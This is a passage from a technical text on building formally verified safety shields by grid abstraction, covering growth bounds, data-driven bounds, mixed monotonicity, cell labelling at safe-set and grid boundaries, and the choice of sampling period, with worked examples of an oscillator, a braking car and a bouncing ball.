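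The matrix L can also depend on the cell. Weber and colleagues prove that the construction stays sound if every cell has its own growth bound, valid for the states in that cell and those within z of it. In the vehicle model, an L that depends only on the input must cover all headings. At speed 0.9 with the wheels straight, it adds 0.024 to the position half-width in both directions. But when the car points almost exactly along the first axis, turning it a few degrees hardly changes its forward progress. For cells with that heading, a local L adds only about 0.002 in the forward direction and still 0.024 sideways. This requires computing a new enclosure K′ and a new exponential for each cell and input. A local L doesn't tighten the bound for the oscillator, because the oscillator's Jacobian is the same everywhere.

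Another remedy works on the oscillator too. Reissig and colleagues point out that one can cover a cell with smaller boxes, apply the growth bound to each, and take all the cells that any of the resulting boxes touches. The boxes exist only during this calculation, and the game still has the original cells. If k × k boxes cover a cell of the oscillator, the total width of their images at τ = 1.2 is

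1.29(1 − 1/k) + 3.32/k.

This is 2.31 for k = 2, 1.80 for k = 4 and 1.50 for k = 10. With many small boxes, the union follows the slanted edges of the rotated cell, which a single box cannot do. The method takes k² integrations per cell and input, or kⁿ in n dimensions.

Dividing the period into shorter integration steps helps only if L changes between them. For the oscillator, two steps of 0.6 each multiply the width by e^{0.6}, which gives the same factor of e^{1.2} as one step of 1.2. For ẋ = x², the trajectories stay below 1.32 in the first half of the period, so a smaller L is valid there and the final radius falls from 0.27 to 0.24. The exact distance from the image of the centre is 0.213 at the upper end of the cell and 0.196 at the lower end. A growth bound gives a box that is symmetric about the image of the centre, so its radius cannot be smaller than 0.213.

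The looseness at long periods has led some researchers to give up growth bounds. In *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control*, Janssens, Banse and colleagues (2025) let the controller choose among several durations for each action. For a vehicle in a maze, using growth bounds and durations of up to 0.5 seconds, they obtained a controller that reaches its target within 97.2 seconds in the worst case. Longer durations produced boxes that could hit obstacles. They then replaced the growth bound with simulations from sample points in each cell, as Uppaal Coshy does, which allowed durations of up to 1.9 seconds. The worst-case time on the new abstraction was 94.1 seconds, 3 per cent less. But their correctness theorem does not cover sampled successors, so the 94.1 seconds is not guaranteed for the real vehicle.

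### Growth bounds from data

A growth bound from the Jacobian requires a model, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out. If the equations are unknown, or buried in block diagrams and lookup tables, the bound has to come from observed trajectories. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, fit one for each cell and input. It has the form

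κ(r) = θ₁r + θ₂,

with a matrix θ₁ and a vector θ₂ of non-negative numbers. These play the roles of e^{Lτ} and the integral. The method runs the system from N random states in the cell and records how far each ends up from the centre's trajectory. A linear program then finds the coefficients with the smallest sum for which κ exceeds every recorded distance by at least a margin γ.

The margin has to cover the states between the samples. Without disturbances, Kazemi and colleagues set it to

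γ = 4Λ(ε · r₁r₂⋯rₙ)^{1/n},

where the rᵢ are the half-widths of the cell and Λ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much one period can stretch the distance between two states. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller ε gives a smaller margin but requires more samples.

Such a fit can beat the Jacobian bound because it is local and accounts for the signs of the Jacobian's entries. For the oscillator at τ = 1.2, Λ is 1.29. Suppose the designer wants a margin of 0.1 on a unit cell and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong bound. The formulas then require about 17,000 trajectories for this cell and input. The margin is added twice to the radius, giving about 0.85, so the box is 1.7 cells wide instead of 3.32 with the Jacobian bound. Halving the margin takes four times as many trajectories, or sixteen times as many if a disturbance acts on both variables.

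For a shield, it matters that the guarantee covers the whole abstraction. If each fitted bound is wrong with probability at most p, the abstraction misses a real transition with probability at most p times the number of cell–input pairs. Kazemi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Devonport and colleagues, whose abstraction is always wrong on some small part of the state space. Their guarantee depends on Λ, however, which they also estimate from samples. They record the largest stretching in each of many batches and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The stated confidence does not account for error in this estimate.

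Refining the grid normally means fitting every bound again. To avoid this, Kazemi and colleagues also fit a bound that compares any two states in a cell, rather than a state with the centre, so that the same coefficients remain valid in smaller cells. How much the bound tightens in a smaller cell depends on the constant term θ₂, which does not shrink with the cell. The linear program minimises the unweighted sum of the coefficients, and if cells are narrower than one unit, a constant satisfies the constraints with the smallest sum. The program would then put nearly everything into θ₂, and refinement would barely tighten the bound. Measuring the state in smaller units, or weighting the sum differently, would avoid this.

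The toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) includes a worked example that fits growth bounds for the same kind of vehicle on a single cell with sides of 1.6. With a margin of 0.067, the fitted bounds are 0.871 and 0.874 for the position and 0.867 for the heading. Two cars under the same inputs keep the same difference in heading, so the true heading bound is the cell's half-width, 0.8, and the fitted bound is exactly this plus the margin.

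*Scen-Opt* also reports an upper bound of 0.0103 on the risk, the probability that a newly drawn trajectory violates the fitted constraint, at a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶. For a shield, a bound that may fail for one state in a hundred is not enough. By the formula of Kazemi and colleagues, extending this result to every state of a cell this large would take a margin of about 0.7, ten times the 0.067 in the example. Keeping the margin at 0.067 would require an ε about a thousand times smaller, and correspondingly more trajectories. Smaller cells need a smaller margin for the same ε, but there are more of them to sample.

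## Derived bounds that use the signs of the dynamics: mixed monotonicity

The growth bound made the oscillator's boxes 3.32 times as wide as the cell because it drops a minus sign. It includes the strength of one variable's effect on another but not its direction. Knowing the direction can remove the need to search the whole cell. For example, if a higher position always lowers the next velocity, the lowest next velocity comes from the cell's right-hand edge.

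### Two corners instead of a whole cell

For a fixed action, F(x) denotes the state one period after x, ignoring disturbances for now. For two states, x ≤ y means that every entry of x is at most the matching entry of y. F is monotone if x ≤ y always implies F(x) ≤ F(y). Every state z in a cell with lower corner a and upper corner b satisfies a ≤ z ≤ b, so if F is monotone, F(a) ≤ F(z) ≤ F(b). Two evaluations of F therefore bound all successors of the cell, however many variables there are.

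Few systems are monotone, and the oscillator is not. The idea still works if the increasing and decreasing influences can be separated. F is mixed-monotone if it has a decomposition function d(x, x̂), which takes two states and satisfies three conditions:

- d(x, x) = F(x);
- d never decreases when x increases;
- d never increases when x̂ increases.

Coogan and Arcak (2015), in *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, prove that every state z of the cell then satisfies

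d(a, b) ≤ F(z) ≤ d(b, a).

The lower bound is d(a, b) because raising the first argument from a to z cannot decrease the value, and neither can lowering the second from b to z, which gives d(z, z) = F(z). The same reasoning in reverse gives the upper bound. A disturbance w with known limits can be included as a further argument alongside x.

One of their examples has two non-negative states and two non-negative disturbances:

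x₁⁺ = 5x₁ − x₂³ + 5w₁²
x₂⁺ = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6w₁w₂.

The decomposition function uses its second argument for x₂ in the first line and for both disturbances in the product w₁w₂. For the cell with x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from 0.3 to 1, and disturbances from 0 to 0.3, it gives a box from (2, 0.36) to (5.423, 4). Each of these four numbers is attained by some state in the cell, so no smaller box would contain every successor. But no single state reaches the corner (2, 0.36), because the first coordinate is 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second is 0.36 only when x₂ = 0.3.

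### Building a decomposition function

In general, if the partial derivative of Fᵢ with respect to xⱼ keeps one sign throughout the region, dᵢ takes the j-th variable from x when the sign is positive and from x̂ when it is negative. Coogan and Arcak show that this choice always gives the smallest box containing the true successors.

If the derivative changes sign but stays between −m and M, a correction term restores the conditions. Either dᵢ uses xⱼ and adds m(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ), or it uses x̂ⱼ and adds M(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ). The correction moves each side of the box outwards by m or M times the cell width, so the option with the smaller constant is usually better.

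The bounds can be much tighter when the derivative limits −m and M are computed for each cell instead of the whole state space. Coogan's tutorial *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems* (2020) applies the same method to a rate of change, ẋ₁ = x₂² + 2. If x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the true rate is between 2 and 2.25. A derivative limit of 10, valid for all x₂ between −5 and 5, gives a range from −7.75 to 12.25. The limit for the cell alone is 1, which gives a range from 1.25 to 3.25. With such local limits, the excess over the true range shrinks with the square of the cell width, because the derivative can only change sign inside a small cell if it is small there. With one limit for the whole state space, the excess shrinks only in proportion to the cell width.

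A system has many decomposition functions, and a valid one can give loose bounds. For F(x) = x/2, the function x − x̂/2 meets all three conditions, but the interval it gives is three times as wide as the true one.

The same thing happens in Coogan and Arcak's model of a flour beetle population. With no larvae present, x₃ adults produce 7.88·x₃·exp(−0.011x₃) larvae in the next two-week step, where the exponential accounts for cannibalism. Their decomposition function takes the first x₃ from x and the one in the exponent from x̂. For 80 to 100 adults, the true number of new larvae lies between 261 and 264, but the decomposition function gives 210 to 327. The upper bound exceeds 265, which Coogan and Arcak show is the most larvae the model can produce. The bounds are loose because the decomposition function lets the two occurrences of x₃ vary independently, although their effects nearly cancel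 over this range.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) trains a neural network as a difference of two monotone networks, g(x) − h(x), so g(x) − h(x̂) is a decomposition function by construction and d does not have to be found afterwards. The bounds can still be loose, and the paper describes finding a tight decomposition as a central challenge.

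### The tight decomposition function

*Tight decomposition functions for mixed monotonicity* (Yang and Ozay, 2019) gives the tightest decomposition function for maps. When x ≤ x̂, let dᵢ(x, x̂) be the minimum of Fᵢ over the box from x to x̂. When x̂ ≤ x, let it be the maximum over the box from x̂ to x. In the first case, raising x shrinks the box, so the minimum cannot fall, and raising x̂ enlarges the box, so the minimum cannot rise. Every map therefore has a decomposition function. No other decomposition function gives tighter bounds, because the corner bound requires dᵢ(a, b) ≤ Fᵢ(z) for every z in the cell, so dᵢ(a, b) cannot exceed the minimum.

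This proves existence but doesn't give a practical method. Evaluating the tight function requires minimising each Fᵢ over the cell, which is the reachability problem that using the two corners was meant to avoid.

Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, did the same for a differential equation ẋ = f(x). Here d decomposes the rate f, and the box comes from solving a system with twice as many variables, the embedding system:

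ẋ = d(x, x̂), x̂̇ = d(x̂, x), starting from x = a and x̂ = b.

At time τ, x is the lower corner of a box that contains all successors and x̂ is the upper corner. The condition on d is weaker than for a map, because dᵢ may depend on its own variable xᵢ in any way. This is enough because a trajectory can leave the moving box through the side where the i-th variable is lowest only when it is on that side, where its i-th variable equals xᵢ. The side therefore only needs to move no faster than the slowest state on it. The tight function uses that state's speed, which is the minimum of fᵢ over the states y in the box with yᵢ = xᵢ.

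Their first example shows how much this restriction to one side helps. The system is ẋ₁ = |x₁ − x₂|, ẋ₂ = −x₁, and the starting box has x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The slowest speed on the left side (x₁ = −1) is 1, and the fastest speed on the right side (x₁ = 1) is also 1, so the box starts by moving right without getting wider. Yang and Ozay's formula, applied to the same rates, takes the extremes over the whole box, which are 0 and 2, so the box widens at once.

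As in the discrete case, the tight function is often awkward to compute. Abate and colleagues note that its closed form usually has separate cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They accept that a looser function may then be preferable.

With one variable there is nothing to minimise, so for the equation ẋ = x² from the previous section we need only the trajectories of the cell's two end points. After 0.3 time units, they take the cell [0.9, 1.1] exactly to [1.233, 1.642]. This interval has width 0.41, whereas the growth bound gave 0.54.

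### The oscillator, first as a map and then as a vector field

In the sampled oscillator with a period of 1.2, only the effect of the position on the next velocity is negative, so

d(x, x̂) = (0.362p + 0.932v, −0.932p̂ + 0.362v).

For the cell [0, 1) × [1, 2), the lower corner of the box is (0.932, −0.570) and the upper corner is (2.226, 0.725). Both sides have length 1.29, so this is the smallest box from the previous section, and it touches six cells.

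Now apply the method to the differential equation ṗ = v, v̇ = −p. Again only one sign is negative, and d(x, x̂) = (v, −p̂). This is the tight function, since neither rate depends on its own variable and each takes its extreme value at an end of the other's range. The embedding system is

ṗ = v, v̇ = −p̂, p̂̇ = v̂, v̂̇ = −p.

Let A = p̂ − p and B = v̂ − v be the widths of the box. Subtracting the equations gives Ȧ = B and Ḃ = A. If both widths start at η, both are ηe^τ at time τ, which is 3.32η for τ = 1.2. Using the signs therefore gives no tighter bound than the growth bound. The same is true for any linear differential equation whose matrix is split by sign, because the widths then obey the growth bound's equation ζ̇ = Lζ.

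The decomposition functions for the map and the vector field are both tight, meaning that no other decomposition function of the same object gives a smaller box. The map's box is the smallest one around the true successors. The vector field's box need not be, and here it is more than two and a half times as wide as the map's. Abate and colleagues say that a smallest box generally cannot be obtained in continuous time.

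The difference comes from how often the method draws a box. The map turns the cell by 69 degrees and then draws one box around it. One could also turn the cell by half the angle, draw a box, turn that box and draw another. For the oscillator, n boxes per period multiply the width by

(cos(τ/n) + sin(τ/n))ⁿ.

At τ = 1.2 this is 1.29 for one box, 1.93 for two, 2.45 for four and 2.97 for twelve. As n grows it approaches e^1.2 = 3.32. The embedding system is the limit in which the method draws a new box at every instant. Each box adds corners, and the next rotation carries them further out. Coogan makes the related observation that, for maps, a tight function gives the smallest box for one step but generally not when iterated.

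Abate and colleagues also derive a box that lies inside the set of successors, by running a decomposition of the time-reversed system. For the oscillator, this inner box is e^−τ times as wide as the cell, or 0.30 times at τ = 1.2. Every cell that meets the inner box is a true successor. For the cell above, this test confirms two of the five true successors.

### What the sampled map costs

Designers use the vector field, even though the map gives the better box, because they usually have the differential equation and not a formula for the map. The signs of the vector field's partial derivatives can often be read off the equations. The signs for the map are those of its sensitivity matrix, which contains the derivative of each final variable with respect to each initial one, and these entries depend on the whole trajectory. For the oscillator they are cos τ and ± sin τ, and cos τ changes sign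 at τ = 1.57 although the equations stay the same.

*TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019) collects these methods in a Matlab library, partly because SCOTS has the growth bound hard-coded. The library offers two ways to bound the sensitivities. Interval arithmetic computes guaranteed bounds from bounds on the derivatives of f, but they are often very loose. The other method samples sensitivities in the cell and then searches for states that violate the sampled bounds. This gives much tighter bounds, but if the search misses a violation, the box would be too small.

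They timed the methods on a traffic model in which each variable is the density of vehicles on one road. The times are in seconds, for a single starting box on a laptop:

| Method | 3 roads | 99 roads |
|---|---|---|
| Growth bound | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Mixed monotonicity, vector field | 0.050 | 4.4 |
| Mixed monotonicity, sampled map, interval arithmetic | 0.28 | 338 |
| Mixed monotonicity, sampled map, sampled limits | 7.0 | not run |

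Computing the limits on the sensitivities took 332 of the 338 seconds. Meyer and colleagues also tried CORA, a tool that uses more flexible shapes than boxes, on a smoothed version of the three-road model. After five hours it had covered 18.3 of the 30 seconds of model time, though they think better settings might have helped. Gridding 99 variables is impractical, so the left column matters more for a shield. In that case, an abstraction needs one bound computation for every cell and input.

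The method for the sampled map also requires disturbances to stay constant during a period, while the growth bound and the embedding system allow them to vary. Suppose a disturbance of up to w₀ acts on both of the oscillator's rates. At τ = 1.2 this restriction makes no difference, because the worst disturbance is constant. At τ = 2.4 a constant disturbance can shift the position by 2.41w₀, but one that switches sign during the period can shift it by 3.06w₀. An abstraction that assumes constant disturbances would then miss real transitions and could allow unsafe actions. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) similarly warns that replacing a continuous set of disturbances with a few extreme ones is sound only if the system has an additional property, such as being monotone in the disturbance as well.

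### From boxes to an abstraction

Coogan and Arcak's algorithm evaluates d at two points for each cell and action, then finds the successors along each axis separately. It took less than a second on their beetle model, which has three variables and 2,376 cells.

Their larger example is a road network with eight queues and two traffic lights. Each light has two settings, giving four actions, and three boxes together describe the cars that may arrive. With 3,600 cells, the abstraction required 86,400 evaluations of d and took 43.8 seconds. It was good enough to produce a controller that, among other requirements, keeps two of the queues below 40 vehicles from some time on. But two-point evaluation only reduces the computation per cell, not the number of cells, and 3,600 cells in eight dimensions means fewer than three intervals per axis on average.

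They also looked for spurious self-loops, where the abstraction lets the system stay in a cell forever although every real trajectory leaves it. To detect one, they compute the cell's image, keep only the part that falls back into the cell, and repeat this with that part until nothing is left. They removed 14 such loops from the beetle model, where the aim was to prove that the larvae eventually become numerous again. A shield doesn't need this step, because a self-loop never causes the safety game to delete a cell.

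Monotonicity does more for a shield than make boxes easy to compute. Suppose that the system is monotone under every action and that lowering any variable of a safe state leaves it safe, as when the aim is to keep queues short. The upper corner of a cell is then its worst state, so an action that is safe there is safe in the whole cell. The problem of the car in front of the pillar, which needed different actions on the two sides of the centre line, does not arise in such a system. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* uses this order on a finite grid. Each round of its computation keeps the set closed under lowering the variables, so the maximal cells are enough to describe it.

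### What a better box cannot remove

Even the smallest box gives the oscillator's cell [0, 1) × [1, 2) five true successors and one false one, because the box has a corner that the rotated square does not reach. Curved images have the same problem. If a car starts from a known point and drives a distance of 1 with an unknown heading between east and north, it ends on a quarter circle. The smallest box around this arc is a square that includes the starting point.

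A change of coordinates can make the box fit better, and *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) studies this for mixed-monotone systems. But a better fit doesn't remove any of the five true successors if the grid and the action stay the same, and the oscillator's winning region was empty on every finite grid even with exact successors.

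*Abstraction of Continuous-time Systems Based on Feedback Controllers and Mixed Monotonicity* changes the action itself, replacing the constant input of each abstract move with a feedback controller that steers one region into another. The resulting abstraction has as many states as the standard one but fewer transitions, and is at least as controllable. Because the controller reacts to the state during the period, the sensors must provide more information than the current cell. This method would not help the uncontrolled oscillator, which has no input to adjust.

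## Labelling cells at the edge of the safe set and of the domain

Growth bounds and decomposition functions determine which cells a move can reach. The safety game also needs a starting set W₀, the cells that count as safe before the first round. Building W₀ from grid cells also excludes some safe states.

### Whole cells only

W₀ contains only cells that lie wholly inside φ, so a straddling cell, which contains both safe and unsafe states, counts as unsafe. *A Provably Correct MPC Approach to Safety Control of Urban Traffic Networks* (2016) applies the same rule to the cells of a road-traffic model.

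When the designer describes the unsafe states as an obstacle, the rule removes every cell that touches it. These cells form the obstacle's outer approximation. The inner approximation of a set consists of the cells that lie wholly inside it, so W₀ is the inner approximation of φ. Using the inner approximation for an obstacle would be unsound. On a grid of 20-centimetre cells, for example, a wall 10 centimetres thick contains no whole cell, so the game would omit the wall.

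Rungger and Zamani apply the same reasoning to tasks with a set of initial states and a target. They take the inner approximation of the target, because a system in a cell that straddles the target's boundary may not have reached the target. They take the outer approximation of the set of initial states, because the controller has to win from every cell in which the system might start.

### The tests in SCOTS

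SCOTS accepts polytopes and ellipsoids. A polytope is the set of states x with Hx ≤ h, where each row of the matrix H describes one flat face. For a cell centred at p, SCOTS considers the box p ± ρ with ρ = η/2 + z, where z is the sensor error that the successor algorithm also allows for. The default value of z is zero. The cell belongs to the inner approximation if this box lies inside the polytope, and to the outer approximation if the box meets it.

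A box with centre p and half-widths ρ passes the inner test if Hᵢp + |Hᵢ|ρ ≤ hᵢ for every row i, where |Hᵢ| takes absolute values entry by entry. The left side is the largest value that row i reaches on the box. For the face x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and cells of width 0.2, the two coordinates of the centre may add up to at most 0.8. A sensor error of 0.05 in each variable lowers this limit to 0.7.

An ellipsoid with centre y is the set of states with |L(x − y)| ≤ 1, where L is a matrix and the bars denote ordinary length. SCOTS computes m, the largest value of |Lx| over the box from −ρ to ρ, and then compares only the cell's centre:

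- inner approximation: |L(p − y)| ≤ 1 − m;
- outer approximation: |L(p − y)| ≤ 1 + m.

By the triangle inequality, |L(x − y)| differs from |L(p − y)| by at most m for every x in the box. The inner test therefore never accepts a cell that sticks out of the ellipsoid, and the outer test never misses a cell that touches it. But the inner test can reject cells that would fit. For example, with cells of width 1 and no sensor error, a disc of radius 3.6 centred on a grid point contains 29 whole cells, of which the inner test accepts 25. It rejects the four cells centred 3 units from the middle along the axes, although their farthest corners are only 3.54 away. The disc has an area of 40.7, but it occupies 25 cells as a target and 61 as an obstacle, where the outer approximation is used.

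### How much the labels lose

Along a flat boundary parallel to the grid, the labels lose a strip of safe states less than one cell wide. If the grid lies at random relative to the boundary, the average width is η/2. A slanted boundary loses more, because a cell is wider when measured across a slant. With ν the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the average width of the strip is

(η/2)(|ν₁| + ⋯ + |νₙ|),

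which is between η/2 and √n · η/2. The lost volume is this width summed over the whole boundary, so it is proportional to η times the boundary's area. For the disc of radius R, the formula gives 4ηR = 14.4, and the exact labels lose 40.7 − 29 = 11.7. The formula neglects the curvature of the boundary, which matters on such a coarse grid.

The strip at the edge of the safe set that whole cells leave uncovered takes up a larger share of the volume as the number of variables n grows. If the safe set is a cube of side 1 and the cells have side η, the cells that lie entirely inside it cover (1 − η)ⁿ of its volume on average. At η = 0.05 they cover 90 per cent in two dimensions and 74 per cent in six.

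If the boundary is parallel to the grid, placing a cell edge on it removes the loss, but the designer has to check which side of the edge is closed. In an example from UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, a water level must stay strictly between 0 and 10, and the grid has half-open cells of width 0.5. The cell [9.5, 10) is safe, but [0, 0.5) is unsafe because it contains one unsafe level, 0.

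A narrow passage can close altogether. A corridor parallel to the grid always contains a whole row of cells if it is at least 2η wide, and never contains a whole cell if it is narrower than η. Between these widths, it depends on where the grid lies. A sensor error adds 2z to both limits. In the vehicle model of the growth-bound section, a cell is 0.2 wide and the successor box at speed 0.9 is about 0.25 wide. A car driving straight along the middle of a row therefore has successors in the rows on both sides, and needs three free rows to get through.

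Keeping the state safe between samples requires removing a further strip from the safe set. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) therefore shrinks the safe set before labelling the cells. If the state never moves faster than M and is sampled with period τ, it is always within Mτ/2 of one of the two neighbouring samples, so shrinking the safe set by Mτ/2 is enough. For a car with a top speed of 1 and a period of 0.3, this removes 0.15 from each side of a corridor, and a finer grid does not reduce the margin.

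### A car that must brake before a wall

The safety game starts from the labels, so any error in them affects all later rounds. Suppose a car drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away. Once a second, the controller chooses whether to brake, and braking lowers the speed by 2 metres per second during the next second. The controller receives the exact speed, which is always an even number of metres per second. The abstraction divides only the distance to the wall into cells, which are 2 metres wide and start at the wall.

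When the car brakes from 2k metres per second, it covers 2k − 1 metres in the next second, so it needs 1 + 3 + ⋯ + (2k − 1) = k² metres to stop. From 10 metres per second, it must therefore begin braking at least 26 metres from the wall.

The grid cell [0, 2) straddles the 1-metre limit and counts as unsafe, so the limit moves out to 2 metres. Even with exact motion from then on, the car would have to begin braking 1 metre earlier at every speed, so the safe set loses a strip along the whole braking curve, not only along the wall.

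The cells also make the motion inexact. Braking from speed 2k moves the cell [L, L + 2) to [L − 2k + 1, L − 2k + 3), which overlaps the cell that starts at L − 2k. In every second of braking, the adversary may therefore continue from that cell's near edge, 1 metre closer to the wall than any real car would be. The table gives the smallest distance, in metres, from which the car can stop in time.

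| Speed (m/s) | Real car | Limit moved to 2 m, exact motion | 2 m cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 8 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 26 | 27 | 32 |

Shifting the grid by 1 metre puts a cell edge on the limit and makes the labels exact. The distance at 10 metres per second then falls from 32 to 31 metres, so the inexact labels account for only one of the six lost metres.

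Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control shield, for a car following another, also forbids actions well before a collision. When the controlled car is standing still, the shield forces it to reverse if the car in front is close or reversing fast. In another zone, the controlled car may stand still but not accelerate.

Sometimes the labels discard only states that could not have been kept safe. If the grid for the bouncing ball has cells of width 0.02, the slow balls in its lowest row include live ones between 1 and 2 centimetres high, and the rule discards them. But these balls move at no more than 1 metre per second, so they rise to about 7 centimetres at most. That is far too low for a hit to take effect, so they would have been lost anyway.

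### Labels from sample points

Uppaal Coshy takes the safety property as a formula in the user's query and cannot check it symbolically over a whole cell. Brorholt and colleagues' paper on the tool explains that it instead checks a regular pattern of n points per dimension in the cell and accepts the cell if all of them are safe. This test never rejects a wholly safe cell, but it can accept one that is partly unsafe.

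The shape of the safe set determines how serious the error is. With at least two points per dimension, the pattern includes the corners of the cell, except that Coshy moves points on the open upper edges slightly inwards. A convex safe set that contains these points also contains everything between them, so the test can be wrong only in a thin strip at the upper edges. In the water tank, the sample at level 0 correctly rules out the cell [0, 0.5).

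Small obstacles are a greater danger because they can fit between the sample points. With three points per dimension on a cell of width 1, the points are 0.5 apart, and a round pillar of radius 0.35 fits between four of them. The game then treats the cell as safe, and the shield may let a car drive into the pillar. To prevent this, the designer can enlarge the obstacle in the formula by half the diagonal of the square between four neighbouring points, here 0.354, since every point of the cell is at most this far from a sample.

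The test is exact when the model represents failure as a separate discrete location. In the Coshy model of the ball, a dead ball moves to a location called Stop, and every cell belongs to a single location, so one sample is enough to label a cell. Half of the 1,430,000 cells are Stop cells and count as unsafe from the start.

### Where the grid ends

A finite grid covers only part of an unbounded state space. SCOTS represents the rest by overflow cells, and its successor algorithm deletes an input even if only an unreachable corner of the successor box touches an overflow cell. *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable* (2018) gives this procedure in pseudo-code and notes that PESSOA uses it too. Other methods, such as the one in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), keep the input and add a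 transition to a single outside state. If that state counts as unsafe, both approaches give the same winning region, because the shield never allows an action that may lead there.

The edge of the grid then acts as a wall, and a fast system has to brake for it. SCOTS users exploit this by turning obstacles into overflow cells, which also reduces the number of transitions. But the edge may not correspond to a physical limit. In Rungger and Zamani's vehicle example, the grid for the heading runs from −π − 0.4 to π + 0.4. A car that starts with heading 0 and keeps turning left reaches the edge after little more than half a turn, although a real car could keep turning.

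*Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) acknowledges that cutting off the state space in this way may make the computed winning region too small. It also notes that many systems have natural limits, such as a robot's workspace or a capacitor's maximum voltage. Cutting off the state space at such a limit does not shrink the winning region, because the system cannot go past it anyway.

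### Coshy's four options

Coshy sends every sample that leaves the grid to a dummy cell, C_out, whose transitions all lead back to itself. The user chooses what happens next:

1. Coshy stops with an error. This is the default.
2. C_out counts as safe.
3. C_out counts as unsafe.
4. Coshy samples states outside the grid and treats C_out as unsafe if any of them is unsafe.

The grid for the ball covers heights from 0 to 11 metres and velocities from −13 to 13 metres per second, but the ball can leave these bounds. Under option 4, Coshy samples states that may never occur, such as a ball in Stop at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26, and labels the outside unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting the ball when it is already fast, since the hit could drive it off the grid. The option 2 shield is more permissive because it lacks this restriction. Brorholt and colleagues trained an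 agent under the option 2 shield that needed about 35 hits in two minutes. None of 10,000 test runs was unsafe, which puts the probability of an unsafe run below 0.053 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

Option 2 works here because the player can keep any ball outside the grid bouncing forever. Such a ball is faster than 13 metres per second or higher than 11 metres, so it reaches the ground at 13 metres per second or more. It keeps at least 85 per cent of this speed, so it leaves the ground at 11 metres per second or more and rises to at least 6.2 metres. It then spends more than a second above 4 metres, where the player can hit it. A hit soon after it passes 4 metres on the way up sends it down fast enough to leave the ground at 11 metres per second or more again, so the player can repeat this after every bounce.

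Option 2 is sound only if the system stays safe while it is outside the grid and re-enters in a winning cell. Coshy checks neither condition, because in the game a ball that enters C_out never comes back.

The braking car violates this condition if it can also accelerate by 2 metres per second each second and the grid ends at a speed of 10 metres per second. At that speed, 20 metres from the wall, it cannot stop in time. Accelerating to 12 takes it off the grid, which counts as a win under option 2. The shield would then forbid braking, which leads to losing cells, and allow accelerating towards the wall.

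Distance is different from speed, because a car beyond the edge of a 50-metre grid, with a speed of at most 10 metres per second, re-enters the grid at least 40 metres from the wall, where it can still stop. Coshy has only one dummy cell, so a single choice has to cover both speed and distance. The designer can extend the speed grid by one row, to include 12 metres per second, and declare that row unsafe. The car then cannot leave the grid by accelerating, and option 2 is sound for distance. The water-tank grid is similarly extended on both sides, running from −1 to 11 although the safe levels lie between 0 and 10.

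## Choosing the sampling period for a given cell size

The successor sets depend on both the sampling period τ and the cell width η, so a period that suits one grid can ruin the shield on another. If the period is very short, the real system moves only a fraction of a cell, but the abstraction allows it to move a whole cell. Over a long period, the successor box spreads across many cells, and the controller cannot correct its decision until the period ends.

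### A car twenty times too fast

Suppose a car creeps forward at 0.1 metres per second, the position cells are 0.2 metres wide and the period is 0.1 seconds. In one period the car moves 1 centimetre, so the cell [0, 0.2) maps to [0.01, 0.21), which overlaps the next cell. As with the drifting system in the first section, the adversary can therefore advance one cell per period, a speed of 2 metres per second, which is twenty times the true speed.

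In general, a state that moves at speed v can advance ⌈vτ/η⌉ cells per period in the abstraction, where the brackets mean rounding up. Its highest abstract speed is

(η/τ) · ⌈vτ/η⌉,

which is never below v and can exceed it by almost η/τ. For the creeping car this gives 0.4 metres per second at a period of 0.5 seconds and 0.2 at 1 second. At 2 seconds the car crosses exactly one cell per period and the speed is right. Halving η and τ together leaves the formula unchanged, so a finer grid does not reduce the spurious speed if the period shrinks with it.

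The table shows this drawback for the braking car of the previous section, which approaches the wall at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The distance cells stay 2 metres wide, and only the period changes. All distances are in metres.

| Period (s) | Periods needed to stop | Distance needed to stop, on the grid | Shield forbids driving on below | Same limit if the exact distance is known |
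|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 102 | 104 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 50 | 54 | 28.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 38 | 44 | 31 |
| 1 | 5 | 32 | 42 | 36 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 30 | 56 | 51 |
| 5 | 1 | 28 | 78 | 76 |

The real car needs 26 metres to stop, whatever the period. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the adversary gains a whole cell in each of the 50 periods, although the car never moves more than 0.99 metres in any of them. With a period of 5 seconds, the grid adds only 2 metres to the stopping distance, but a car that does not brake now will travel 50 metres before the next decision. The shield is least restrictive with a period of 1 second.

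The best sampling period is shorter when the cells are smaller. With cells of 0.1 metres and a period of 0.1 seconds, the car can stop from 28.5 metres away, and the shield lets it keep driving until it is 29.5 metres away. However, this grid needs twenty times as many cells.

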